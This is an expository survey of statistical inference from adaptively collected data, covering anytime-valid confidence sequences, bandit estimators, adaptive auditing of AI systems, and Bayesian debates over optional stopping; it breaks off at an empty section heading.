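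Technology companies use anytime-valid tests to decide whether new software is safe to release. In a 2026 article, Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes canary tests, in which a small random group of devices receives an update before everyone else. As the data arrive, engineers compare measurements such as loading times with those from a control group, and stop the release if performance gets worse. They want to stop as early as possible, because waiting for a sample size fixed in advance would expose more users to the fault.

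One test may track hundreds of measurements, which creates many chances for a false alarm. Lindon recommends a procedure called e-BH, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false, regardless of how the measurements depend on one another. With 200 measurements and a 5% limit, a single alarm requires evidence of at least 4,000, while ten alarms at once require at least 400 each.

Lindon argues that AI agents will need the same protection. An agent that investigates a failed release might guess the cause, edit the code, run another test and use the result to choose its next guess. Without a correction, one false finding can mislead it for many rounds. Lindon calls formal guarantees "the only protection available", which is too strong, since repeating an experiment on fresh data also exposes false findings. His article describes how the methods are used but gives no measured error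 rates. In a canary test, the adaptive choices are mostly when to stop and what to test next, because devices enter each group at random.

Auditing an AI system also involves adaptive sampling. Testers often examine only 10 to 50 cases, chosen by following up on earlier failures. The overall error rate in such a sample does not measure the system's average performance. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what an auditor can still conclude from the sample, and set up two opposed hypotheses.

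The hypothesis being tested is that the system has no failure mode, meaning that its average score is at least a threshold q in every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of cases, such as 5%. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and scores the answer. The auditor's wealth is then multiplied by the probability of that score under a success rate below q, divided by its probability under q.

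For example, suppose the threshold is 80% and the auditor bets on a success rate of 60%. A wrong answer doubles the auditor's wealth and a right one multiplies it by 0.75. In a subgroup with exactly 80% success, the average multiplier is 1, and with higher success it is lower. Five wrong answers in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to 32, enough to reject the hypothesis of at least 80% success at the 5% level. In a subgroup where the system succeeds only half the time, about 15 cases would typically be enough. The calculation is the same whether a person chooses the cases on a hunch or an automated search chooses them.

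The *auditor's* hypothesis is that, from round m at the latest, the search will pick only failing subgroups. From that round, the auditor places bets that pay off when the system answers correctly. If the system gives enough correct answers, the auditor rejects the hypothesis and the system passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before round m, because an auditor who hasn't yet found a failing subgroup might still find one.

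The two hypotheses can't both be true, so running both tests together needs no extra correction. Both are false when a failure mode exists but the auditor never finds it. A pass therefore shows only that this search found no failure mode, whereas rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that one exists, whoever did the search. The two hypotheses become opposites in the limit of large m if the auditor is certain to find a failure mode eventually whenever one exists.

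In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to simulate systems that did worse on chemistry, particularly at higher educational levels. Adaptive auditors found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. The fixed plans often passed the faulty systems, and although those verdicts were correct for the audits performed, they could easily mislead a reader. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases.

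They also audited a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the threshold at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement without being given each case's category.

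### What the proof needs and what breaks it

The interval for an arm's mean rests on four conditions:

- The learner makes each choice before seeing the outcome, and the analyst keeps every outcome.
- Given the past and the choice, the expected reward is the quantity of interest.
- The noise has limited tails: for a known σ and every L, the expected value of exp(L × noise) is at most exp(L²σ²/2).
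- The analyst names the arm and fixes ρ in advance.

The learner's rule can be secret, deterministic or badly designed, and it need not explore. If it abandons an arm after two pulls, the interval for that arm is still valid but very wide. Off-policy intervals need a fifth condition, that the analyst knows the propensities and that the learner had a nonzero probability of choosing every action the new policy might take.

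**Keeping data according to their outcomes.** The intervals remain valid when a learner chooses an arm because it looks promising, but not when results are dropped because they look bad. Suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a faulty pipeline loses half of the −1 results. The average of the remaining results is then too high by 1/3 in expectation. After 100 retained pulls, the interval with a half-width of 0.304 misses the true mean about 60% of the time, and the miss rate rises with more data. An auditor who draws many cases from a subgroup and records only the failures makes the same mistake. No choice of martingale can correct the bias unless the analyst knows how the data were lost.

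UCB algorithms choose without randomness, so they give most actions a probability of zero, which makes off-policy intervals impossible. Thompson sampling randomises, but its probabilities can be hard to compute. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (Liang and Bojinov, 2024) proposes mixing any bandit algorithm with a share of purely random assignment. This share can fall to zero, provided it falls more slowly than 1/t^(1/4), where t is the number of rounds. The intervals for the difference between two arms then keep shrinking, although their guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

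A similar problem arises when people check the work of an automated judge. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm that uses a language model to score customer-service records at about one cent each, and can pay about 20 cents for a human audit. The firm audits the cases that look doubtful. The paper proves that a plain average of those audits can stay biased no matter how many the firm collects. But the firm sets the audit probabilities itself, so it can weight each audit by the inverse of its probability and use the result to correct the model's scores. In a ticket-classification task, this method picked the best system in all 40 trials and cut the cost of audits by 90%.

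If noise is unbounded and extreme rewards are common enough, the expected value of exp(L × noise) is infinite and M is no longer a supermartingale. Rewards between 0 and 1 always meet the condition with σ = 1/2, which is why many of these methods assume them. For rare events, that σ is much larger than necessary, but replacing it with an estimate from the data can break the guarantee. If an event happens 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 observations, and the estimated spread is then zero. In simulations by Howard and colleagues, intervals with this substitution were too narrow and missed the true value too often. They instead predict each outcome from earlier ones and build the interval from the squared prediction errors. This interval is valid for any bounded rewards and was only slightly wider in large samples.

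If an arm's true mean changes over time, the confidence sequence has no single value to cover. Each interval instead covers the average of the arm's mean over the rounds in which the learner pulled it. That average can be misleading, because if sales rise at weekends and the learner shows a page mostly at weekends, the page looks better than it is. Analysts often report only the overlap of all the intervals so far, since every interval should contain the true value if the mean is constant. Under drift, the overlap may not cover the average and can become empty. With a constant mean, the overlap becomes empty at most 5% of the time, so an empty overlap is a useful warning of drift.

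*Design-Based Inference for Multi-arm Bandits* (Ham, Bojinov and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the average reward an arm would have given over all rounds so far. The method allows rewards to drift in any way and relies only on the randomness in the learner's choices. It requires bounded rewards and propensities strictly between zero and one, and its exact intervals also require a lower limit on the propensities before the experiment starts.

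The off-policy methods of Waudby-Smith and colleagues also allow drift, as long as the learner's actions don't cause it. In self-play the learner's actions do cause drift, because the opponent changes as the learner improves. An interval can still cover the expected result given the games actually played, but we can no longer use it to infer what would have happened if the learner had used another strategy from the start.

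A guarantee that holds for each arm at every stopping time can still fail when an analyst reports the best of ten arms. The simplest remedy is to give each arm a tenth of the permitted error. With ρ = 10 and 100 pulls, this increases the half-width from 0.304 to 0.378, and the analyst can then report whichever arm came out best. Kaufmann and Koolen avoid dividing the error by multiplying the arms' martingales together. The product is also a martingale, and it grows large if many averages are moderately wrong at the same time. The resulting region excludes such combinations, so it gives tighter intervals for quantities that involve several arms, such as a weighted sum of their means or the lowest mean.

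## The view that ordinary intervals can be repaired: reweighting and stable collection

A confidence sequence has to hold under every sampling rule, including rules that stop sampling an arm when its estimate is most misleading. Many statisticians see this as protection against rules that nobody used. Analysts usually know which algorithm collected the data and can use that knowledge to get a narrower interval.

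In the earlier example with 100 pulls, the confidence sequence extended 3.04 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval. An experiment using the confidence sequence would need about 2.4 times as many pulls to get an equally narrow interval. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, add that clinical trials and online courses often have a set length, and that every extra participant costs money. Their organisers therefore gain little from being able to stop at any time, and narrowing a wide interval by adding participants is expensive.

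The ordinary interval, known as a Wald interval, depends on the central limit theorem. In a large non-adaptive sample, the error of an average divided by its standard error follows the standard normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 of zero. This result can fail when data are collected adaptively. The proposed repairs change either the analysis or the collection rule to restore it.

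### Why the bell curve disappears when arms tie

Zhang and colleagues study data that arrive in batches, as when an app serves many users at once and updates its rule between rounds. Their simplest case has two arms and two batches. The learner assigns the first batch by coin flip and the second by Thompson sampling, with each arm's probability kept away from zero and one. The analyst then estimates the gap between the arms by least squares, which here means subtracting one arm's average from the other's.

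If one arm is better, a large first batch reveals which one. The probabilities of choosing each arm in the second batch then settle at predictable values, and the estimate is approximately normal. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the arms are equally good, the estimate does not approach a normal distribution as the batches grow. They prove similar results for ε-greedy and UCB.

Ordinary intervals can fail here because the number of times each arm is pulled stays random. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. A trial splits its first half evenly between two equally good arms, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever arm is ahead. Which arm that is depends only on chance, so arm 1 ends with 70% of all pulls in half of the runs and 30% in the other half, however large the trial is. The early rewards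 that determine an arm's number of pulls also enter its average, so we can't treat the number of pulls as fixed in advance.

The damage may be slight. With two very large batches and Thompson sampling probabilities kept between 5% and 95%, the limiting distribution implies that a nominal 5% two-sided test gives a false alarm about 5.4% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues simulated 25 batches with the same limits on the probabilities, coverage fell below 95% even when the arms differed, as long as the gap was small compared with the noise.

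That last finding matters because exact ties are rare in practice, but for any batch size there is some small, nonzero gap at which the normal approximation is poor. An analyst can't know in advance how much data is enough, because that depends on the unknown gap. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, has the same problem. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* likewise notes that Thompson sampling and ε-greedy don't converge uniformly to a limiting policy, although some specialised algorithms may.

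### Dividing by the propensity

One repair uses the importance weights from off-policy evaluation, here for a policy that would always pull the same arm. Write e for that arm's propensity in a given round and Y for the reward. Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) gives the round a score of

Y/e if the learner pulled the arm, and 0 otherwise,

and averages the scores over all T rounds. As before, each score equals the arm's true mean on average. IPW then divides by T, which is fixed, whereas an ordinary average divides by the arm's number of pulls, which depends on past rewards. IPW is therefore unbiased.

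Reweighting adds noise. Suppose drug A has a recovery rate of 60% and a propensity of 0.1. A patient who receives A and recovers, which happens 6% of the time, scores 10, and everyone else scores 0. The scores average 0.6, which matches the recovery rate, but their variance is 5.64.

Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW) reduces the noise by starting from a prediction m of the arm's mean, which the analyst computes from earlier rounds only. The score becomes

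m + (Y − m)/e if the learner pulled the arm, and m otherwise.

With a perfect prediction of 0.6, the variance falls from 5.64 to 2.4. A bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but leaves it unbiased, because the correction exactly cancels any error in m on average.

Neither version guarantees that the estimate follows a bell curve. With a good prediction, a score's variance is about σ²/e, where σ² is the variance of the rewards and e is the propensity, so it depends on the learner's past choices. In the two-stage trial, arm 1's propensity is 0.5 in the first half, then 0.9 if the arm took the lead or 0.1 if it fell behind. The accumulated variance of the estimate is about 1.56σ²/T in the first case and 6σ²/T in the second. Over many repetitions, the estimates form a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, which has heavier tails than a normal curve, and smaller propensities make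 the wide part wider.

Hadad and colleagues solve this by giving each round an adaptive weight h, which depends only on the past. They estimate the mean as the sum of h × score divided by the sum of h. Each round contributes variance of about h²σ²/e to the numerator. If h is the square root of e, that contribution is about σ² in every round, whatever the learner did. The total variance is then no longer random, and the estimate's error divided by its estimated standard error follows the bell curve.

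Square-root weights are a compromise between equal weights, which reproduce the noisy AIPW estimate, and weights proportional to e, which almost reproduce the ordinary average and its problems. In the two-stage trial, square-root weights give a valid interval with a standard error only about 1% larger than the ordinary one when the arm led and 7% larger when it trailed.

The theorem behind the method requires that propensities be known and above zero, that the effective amount of data on the arm grow without limit, and that no small number of rounds dominate the total. Either the prediction must also converge to the truth or the propensities must converge. No weighting can repair the interval for an arm that the learner pulls only a handful of times and then drops.

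Hadad and colleagues found in their own experiments that the method compared well with alternatives on coverage and width. Tests by others are a little less favourable. Zhang and colleagues found too many false alarms with square-root weights in small samples, although the error rate was correct from about 500 observations. *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (2021) reports slightly too many false alarms under Thompson sampling, a problem that persisted as the experiment went on.

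### Analysing each batch separately

Zhang and colleagues' repair needs no propensity weighting. Past rewards may have influenced the learner's probabilities of pulling each arm, but those probabilities are fixed throughout a batch. In a large batch, each arm's share of the pulls will be close to its probability, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies within every batch.

Suppose there are T batches of n observations. In batch t, let D be the difference between the two arms' averages, and let N₀ and N₁ be their numbers of pulls. The standardised error for the batch is

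Z_t = √(N₀N₁/(nσ²)) × (D − true gap).

Whatever happened in earlier batches, Z_t is approximately standard normal, so the Z's from different batches behave like independent draws. Their sum divided by √T is also approximately standard normal, and a 95% interval for the gap contains the values that keep this quantity between −1.96 and 1.96. Zhang and colleagues call this method batched least squares.

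It is valid whether or not the arms tie, and it remains valid under some kinds of drift. If users lose interest during a study, both arms' rewards may fall, but a comparison within each batch is unaffected as long as the gap between the arms stays the same. When the gap may change, the analyst can instead compute one interval per batch and divide the permitted error among the intervals.

The method gives every batch the same weight, even though an unevenly split batch provides less information about the gap. With one evenly split batch and one split 90 to 10, the interval is about 15% wider than the ordinary one. Both arms also have to appear in every batch, so the learner must keep exploring.

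Zhang and colleagues compared the available methods in 100,000 simulated experiments per setting, with 25 observations in each batch. Ordinary least squares gave too many false alarms. Below about 300 observations, the batched method controlled false alarms more reliably than adaptive weighting, which had slightly more power to detect a real gap when rewards were stable. The W-decorrelated estimator, an older correction, controlled false alarms but had very little power, because it gives each further pull of an arm less weight than the one before. A test built from a martingale bound also had very little power.

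*Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* confirms in simulations that the batched method controls false alarms, but reports extremely low power, especially in small samples. These results are less favorable than those of Zhang and colleagues partly because the true gap was smaller, at about 0.16 standard deviations compared with 0.25 in Zhang and colleagues' main simulations.

### Algorithms whose pull counts settle down

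The analyst can keep the ordinary interval unchanged if the learner collects data in a suitable way. Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei gave the condition in 1982. An algorithm is stable if, for every arm, there is a non-random number N* that grows without limit and satisfies

N/N* → 1 in probability,

where N is the arm's actual number of pulls. In other words, someone who knew the true means could predict before the experiment roughly how often the learner would pull each arm.

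Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, show why this is enough. The standardised error of an arm's average is

√(N*/N) × (total noise in the arm's rewards)/√N*.

Stability makes the first factor tend to one. The total noise is a martingale, and dividing it by √N* gives it an accumulated variance proportional to N/N*, which also tends to a constant. A martingale central limit theorem then gives a normal limit. Without stability, the accumulated variance stays random and the limit is generally not normal, so stability is close to necessary as well as sufficient.

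UCB1 is stable even when several arms tie for best. After T total pulls, its bonus for an arm pulled N times is √(2 log T/N). For rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and T = 10,000, this is about 4.3 standard errors, so the bonus outweighs most random differences between tied arms. An arm that falls behind in pulls has a larger bonus, so the learner soon returns to it.

In the worst case, however, UCB1's regret grows like √(KT log T) for K arms and T total pulls, while the best achievable rate is √(KT). The MOSS algorithm reaches that rate by cutting the bonus for arms it has already pulled often. An arm pulled N times gets a bonus of √(log(T/(KN))/N), or zero if the logarithm is negative. With two arms and 10,000 total pulls, an arm's bonus is only 0.83 standard errors after 2,500 pulls and zero after 5,000.

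Praharaj and Khamaru prove that MOSS and eight related algorithms are unstable when all arms are equally good. Suppose two arms have had similar numbers of pulls a quarter of the way through. Arm 2's average may be slightly low at that moment, and arm 1's index may then stay above arm 2's until the end because the bonus is too small to correct the difference. Arm 1 then receives every remaining pull and finishes with at least three-quarters of the total. The probability of such a run doesn't shrink as T grows, so no fixed N* can describe the pulls.

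They also simulated two identical arms for 10,000 pulls, repeating each experiment 5,000 times. The ordinary interval showed "substantial undercoverage" for every algorithm in the group. It is still unknown whether any algorithm of this optimistic type can be stable and achieve the best worst-case regret. The bias formulas in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* require a strengthened form of stability, so they don't apply to MOSS with tied best arms either.

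| Algorithm | One best arm | Several arms tied for best |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | Stable | Stable |
| MOSS and its relatives | Not covered by the proof | Unstable if all arms are equal |
| Thompson sampling | Stable | Unstable |
| Thompson sampling with added optimism | Stable | Stable |
| ε-greedy in batches | Stable | Unstable |

The fourth row comes from *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026). Yan and Zhong first explain why standard Thompson sampling fails. With two arms and Gaussian rewards, the algorithm picks arm 1 next with probability Φ(Z), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and Z is the difference between the arms' averages divided by its standard error. An analyst would later use the same Z to test whether the arms differ. When they don't, Z keeps fluctuating by about one unit however long the experiment lasts, and the learner's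 choices fluctuate with it.

Halder, Pan and Khamaru proposed in 2025 that the learner draw from a wider distribution than its posterior. Multiplying the variance by s changes the probability of picking arm 1 from Φ(Z) to Φ(Z/√s), where Z is arm 1's lead in standard errors. Yan and Zhong recommend s = (1 + log log T)², which is about 9.5 for T = 3,200 rounds. With that value, if arm 1 is one standard error ahead, the modified version picks it 63% of the time, compared with 84% for standard Thompson sampling. Another remedy leaves the variance unchanged and adds a UCB-style bonus, which favours arms with few pulls.

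Yan and Zhong prove that both remedies are stable for any fixed number of arms and any number of ties. The tied arms end up with equal shares of the pulls, and an inferior arm with gap Δ receives about 2s log(T/s)/Δ² pulls under the wider distribution. In simulations with six arms, three tied for best, coverage was close to 95% for both remedies and clearly lower for standard Thompson sampling. In tests of whether two arms were equal, both remedies gave fewer false alarms than standard Thompson sampling and detected real differences more often.

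Stability reduces reward because the learner tries inferior arms more often. The upper bound on regret rises by roughly a factor of s. In theory s can grow as slowly as we like, which would keep this increase small, but a choice such as log log log T is still below 1 after a million rounds, so it would narrow the distribution instead of widening it. The useful evidence comes from the simulation with the larger s, where regret rose visibly but moderately.

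*Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) applies a similar idea to algorithms that set their selection probabilities directly. It replaces the pull counts in Lai and Wei's condition with average selection probabilities, which are easier for these algorithms to control.

### Fixed participants and selected questions

Most of these results assume that participants are random draws from one large population. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) drops this assumption and treats each person's outcome under each treatment as fixed, so all the randomness comes from treatment assignment. It proves guarantees for Wald intervals built from IPW and AIPW estimates, in bandits and in several designs that balance participants' characteristics. These intervals describe the people in the experiment, and applying them to anyone else requires a further argument.

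Intervals that are valid for each arm separately still don't guarantee coverage for an arm that the analyst picked because of its results. *Post-ADC Inference* (2026) handles this problem after active data collection by conditioning on the selections that the data produced. Conditioning truncates the estimate's normal distribution. The interval contains every possible true value for which the observed estimate would fall outside both 2.5% tails of the truncated distribution.

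Correcting an interval for selective reporting can make it much wider. Suppose an estimate has a standard error of 1, and a company reports it only if it exceeds 1. For an observed value of 4, the corrected interval runs from 1.96 to 5.96, almost the same as the ordinary one. For an observed value of 1.5, the ordinary interval runs from −0.46 to 3.46 and the corrected one from about −6.0 to 3.3. The lower limit falls so far because an estimate that barely passed the threshold provides little information about how low the true value might be.

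### What health researchers have measured

In principle, anyone planning an adaptive trial can simulate it and count how often the intervals miss. A review by Song and colleagues shows that published health research rarely reports the result. They searched six databases and ended with 36 studies that met their criteria. The table shows how many of these reported a numerical result for each property.

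| Property | Studies where it was relevant | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to detect a real effect | 32 | 26 |
| False-alarm rate | 32 | 23 |
| Bias of the estimate | 35 | 8 |
| Coverage of the interval | 12 | 5 |

Twelve is a small number, and the search required terms related to hypothesis testing, so it may have missed studies that focused on estimation. The review also covers only peer-reviewed work in English. Even so, researchers have paid far more attention to tests than to intervals. Most of the evidence comes from theory and simulation, and only five of the 36 studies were applied.

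Of the studies, 23 adjusted the final analysis for adaptive allocation, 12 relied on properties of the design, and one used a conventional analysis with no adjustment. Two simulations show how much the combination of design and analysis matters. In one, with 600 participants, an adaptive design with a matching analysis assigned 58% of participants to the better treatment and raised power from 74% to 85%, with almost no change in false alarms. In the other, with 116 participants, a bandit rule assigned 88% to the better treatment, but power fell from 90% to 24%.

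### Deterministic rules, finite samples and early looks

Critics object that IPW and AIPW, like off-policy intervals, don't work with rules that choose without randomness, such as UCB1 and MOSS.

Supporters can answer that an experimenter who plans ahead may either add randomness or use a stable deterministic rule such as UCB1, which needs no propensities. This is a good answer for new experiments, but it doesn't help someone who inherits records from MOSS with arms that may be tied, because MOSS is deterministic and unstable. A confidence sequence for each arm's mean would still be valid.

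A more general weakness is that the guarantees only describe what happens as the sample grows without limit, and an algorithm can approach that limit very slowly. UCB1 keeps the indices of two tied arms nearly equal. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and one arm's average happens to be a standard error ahead, balancing the indices gives that arm about 66% of 10,000 pulls and still 63% of a million, although in theory its share eventually approaches 50%. Hadad and colleagues similarly argue that even when propensities converge in the long run, experimenters seldom collect much data after convergence, since a limited budget is often why they run an adaptive experiment.

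Defenders of this view reply that an approximation can be good enough long before the limit. For tied arms under UCB1, the errors on the two sides of the interval largely cancel, as we saw earlier. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) reports that the lowest coverage of Wald intervals in its simulations was between 94% and 96%, and that non-adaptive allocation did no better. The adaptive schemes included Neyman allocation, which assigns more participants to treatments with noisier outcomes. Such schemes don't aim to favor the best arm, so this is weaker evidence about bandits that do. For those, the safest course is to simulate the planned algorithm, including cases where the arms are nearly tied.

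Finally, these intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen without looking at the results. Checking an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%. Reweighting and stability don't prevent this. Researchers can plan a few interim looks in advance and use stricter thresholds to allow for them, as clinical trials commonly do. This works better for a trial with a protocol and an end date than for an online service whose engineers watch the results all day.

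## The view that a Bayesian posterior needs no correction

Many Bayesians accept that adaptive collection biases averages and that checking the data repeatedly produces false alarms, but deny that a posterior needs correction for either. They would analyse data from a bandit as if someone had fixed every pull in advance.

### Why the collection rule cancels

In Bibaut and Kallus's formula for the probability of a dataset, write G for the product of all the learner's choice probabilities and Q(θ) for the product of all the outcome probabilities, where θ is the unknown. Bayes' theorem then gives

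posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × G × Q(θ) / [sum over every possible θ′ of prior(θ′) × G × Q(θ′)].

However complicated G is, it doesn't contain θ, so it is the same number in every term and cancels. The analyst doesn't need to know the propensities, and the learner doesn't need to randomise, so the method works with records from UCB1 or MOSS.

In the earlier three-pull experiment, suppose arm 1 gave 1 twice and arm 2 gave 0 once. With a uniform prior, the posterior density for arm 1's mean m1 is proportional to m1², so the posterior mean is 0.75. The posterior is the same whether the learner pulled arm 1 again because it was ahead or because the plan required it.

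The cancellation depends on the learner using only recorded data. If a doctor gives drug A to patients who look healthy and doesn't write this down, her choices carry information about recovery that the analyst's formula omits. The outcome model must also be correct, including how it handles any drift in recovery rates during the trial.

### The stopping rule principle

The same argument covers the decision to stop collecting data. Suppose a clinic observes seven recoveries and three failures, and wants to know whether the recovery rate θ is above 50%. If it planned to treat ten patients, the one-sided p-value is 0.17. If it planned to continue until the third failure, the p-value is 0.09. The p-values differ because the two plans allow different sets of possible results. The likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of θ, is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³ under both plans.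 A Bayesian with a uniform prior therefore gives 89% probability to a rate above 50% in either case.

The stopping rule principle holds that the reason for stopping should not affect conclusions about θ. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage defended it in the 1960s, even for experimenters who stop only when the data meet a condition that is sure to be met eventually. The stopping rule principle follows from the broader likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the evidence about θ. Berger and Wolpert argue for the broader principle in *The Likelihood Principle* (1988).

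Berger and Wolpert object to judging evidence by averages over data that nobody observed. In one example, an instrument gives no reading 99% of the time and otherwise reports θ exactly. Someone who gets a reading of 5 knows that θ is 5, although a repeat of the experiment would probably give no reading. They accept that a statistician can consistently care only about a procedure's long-run performance, as Neyman did. But they think scientists run experiments to learn about a particular θ, and cite Savage's remark that his only use for a confidence interval was "to have confidence in it".

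In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Peter Armitage agreed that posteriors don't depend on the stopping rule, but counted this against them. He worried about an investigator who deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) explains that, for statisticians who share this worry, the relevant error rate is the chance of a nominally significant result at *any* point where the experiment might stop. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* argues instead that rational updating shouldn't depend on when someone decides to stop.

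### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

A posterior also produces forecasts, which a Bayesian should expect to be calibrated in the long run. Suppose that each day a forecaster updates his prior on everything he has seen and gives a probability of rain for the next day. Someone selects days to check, deciding whether to include each day before its weather is known. Let π be the average forecast over the selected days and p the proportion of those days on which it rained. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that, according to the forecaster's own probabilities, p − π tends to zero with probability one as the number of selected days grows.

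The proof again uses a martingale. Each forecast error, the outcome minus its stated probability, has an expected value of zero given the past. The total error over the selected days is therefore a martingale, and the average error over those days tends to zero. The selection may depend on earlier results, and the forecaster may choose which event to forecast next, so the theorem covers learners that pick their own data. It would fail if the selection could depend on the outcome being forecast, because someone could then check only the dry days.

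This argument is weak because it relies on the forecaster's own probabilities. If a forecaster predicts temperatures, and over many days 80% of them turn out higher than the value he thought they were equally likely to fall above or below, then under his own probabilities this was almost impossible, so he has to attribute it to bad luck. Adjusting his forecasts to match his record would be incoherent, meaning his probabilities would contradict one another. Dawid regarded this as a serious problem for the theory, since no sensible forecaster is so sure of himself.

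The theorem does give actual calibration under mild conditions, when the forecaster's model includes the true distribution, his prior covers the whole model and enough data would reveal the truth. Oakes (1985) showed in a reply that no prior can guarantee calibration in every case. If it rained whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, forecasts below 50% would always be too low and the rest too high. An opponent in a game can react to forecasts in this way, although real weather doesn't.

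According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a forecaster who knows the outcomes of all earlier events always expects to be calibrated, but one without that knowledge expects this only under further conditions. An active learner doesn't learn the outcome for any example whose label it never requests.

### Right on average, wrong at a fixed truth

Berger and Wolpert show that a procedure's coverage, averaged over the prior, equals the posterior probability that its interval contains θ, averaged over the data. A 95% posterior interval therefore has 95% coverage on average over the prior, but not necessarily at each value of θ.

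The three-pull experiment is a small example of the difference. The posterior mean for arm 1 averages 0.5, which is exactly right, when the two true means come from a uniform prior, but it averages about 0.49 when both are fixed at 0.5. Optional stopping can produce a far larger gap.

Suppose observations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst uses a flat prior, which treats every possible mean alike. After n observations, the 95% posterior interval is the average plus or minus 1.96/√n, the same as the ordinary confidence interval. An experimenter who wants to report an effect keeps sampling until this interval excludes zero.

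If the true mean is zero, she will still succeed with probability one. Statisticians call this sampling to a foregone conclusion. The interval excludes zero when |S|/√n exceeds 1.96, where S is the sum of the n observations. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this ratio keeps returning to values close to √(2 log log n), which grows without limit. She may have to wait a long time, since her chance of success is about 37% within 100 observations, 53% within a thousand and 80% within a million. When she stops, the posterior gives at least 97.5% probability to an effect in the direction she observed, although the true mean is zero.

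Bayesians blame the flat prior. Its total is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution, and the guarantee can't describe an average over it. A proper prior, whose total is one, restores the average. With a standard normal prior on the mean, exactly 95% of the experimenter's final intervals contain the true value when that value is drawn from the prior. If the true mean is exactly zero, she still eventually gets an interval that excludes it, but the guarantee holds because this prior gives zero probability to a mean of exactly zero.

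Someone who takes "no effect" seriously should therefore give it a positive prior probability, such as one half. With a prior of one half, the posterior probability of no effect falls to 5% only if the Bayes factor reaches 19. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative, averaged over the alternative's prior, divided by their probability under no effect. If there is no effect, the Bayes factor is a martingale that starts at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 19 is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%.

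In 1996, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld gave conditions under which no investigator can be sure in advance of reaching a chosen conclusion. The basic reason is that a hypothesis's posterior probability is a martingale under the investigator's own prior. If she now gives a hypothesis a probability of 10%, she must think there is at most a one in eight chance that the probability will ever reach 80%. This limit does not hold for flat priors, because they violate countable additivity, the standard rule for adding the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases.

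### Priors that nobody would bet on

These replies assume that the analyst believes the prior. In practice, many priors are defaults chosen for convenience or good mathematical properties. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) examine what happens to the guarantee under such priors in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*.

In 2014, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder published a simulation in support of optional stopping. It compared the hypothesis that a mean was zero with the hypothesis that it was drawn from a standard normal prior, using 20,000 experiments generated under each. Each experiment stopped when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or after 25 observations. The odds were calibrated. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1, for example, about 3.5 times as many came from the favoured hypothesis as from the other.

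De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the size of the effect. In their example, wheat grows to an average of 1 metre with the old fertiliser and 1.3 metres with the new one. The analyst uses a Cauchy distribution, a common default, as the prior for the effect. The posterior odds were slightly miscalibrated with ten observations per experiment, but the error was much larger with optional stopping, and experiments that stopped early overstated the odds. Other effect sizes gave similar results.

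A Bayesian might answer that the right test averages over the prior instead of fixing the effect. That is hard to defend for this prior, which gives a new fertiliser a more than one in twenty chance of making maize grow at least six metres taller. De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians about Jeffreys' prior, a default prior for the bias of a coin, and offered them a bet that wins 11 cents if the chance of heads is within 0.01 of zero or one, and loses a dollar if it is between 0.49 and 0.51. The bet is favourable under that prior, but most of those willing to use the prior refused the bet.

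Some default priors cause a more basic problem because they depend on the design. The g-prior, a popular prior for regression, is scaled by the study's input values. If a researcher adds three pots of wheat to the original twenty, the prior changes, and it isn't clear which version she should use to decide whether to stop. The problem is worse in active learning because the learner chooses inputs in response to earlier labels, so the prior depends on the data and the cancellation argument no longer applies. Jeffreys' prior for a coin also depends on the stopping rule, and under some rules its integral is infinite.

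As an exception, when the noise level is unknown but plays the same role in both hypotheses, a standard default prior for it keeps the odds calibrated at every noise level, even with optional stopping. This guarantee doesn't extend to the effect the study is trying to measure. Even a Bayesian who believes her prior should care about optional stopping, because it makes her conclusions more sensitive to small changes in that prior.

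### Turning a posterior into a confidence sequence

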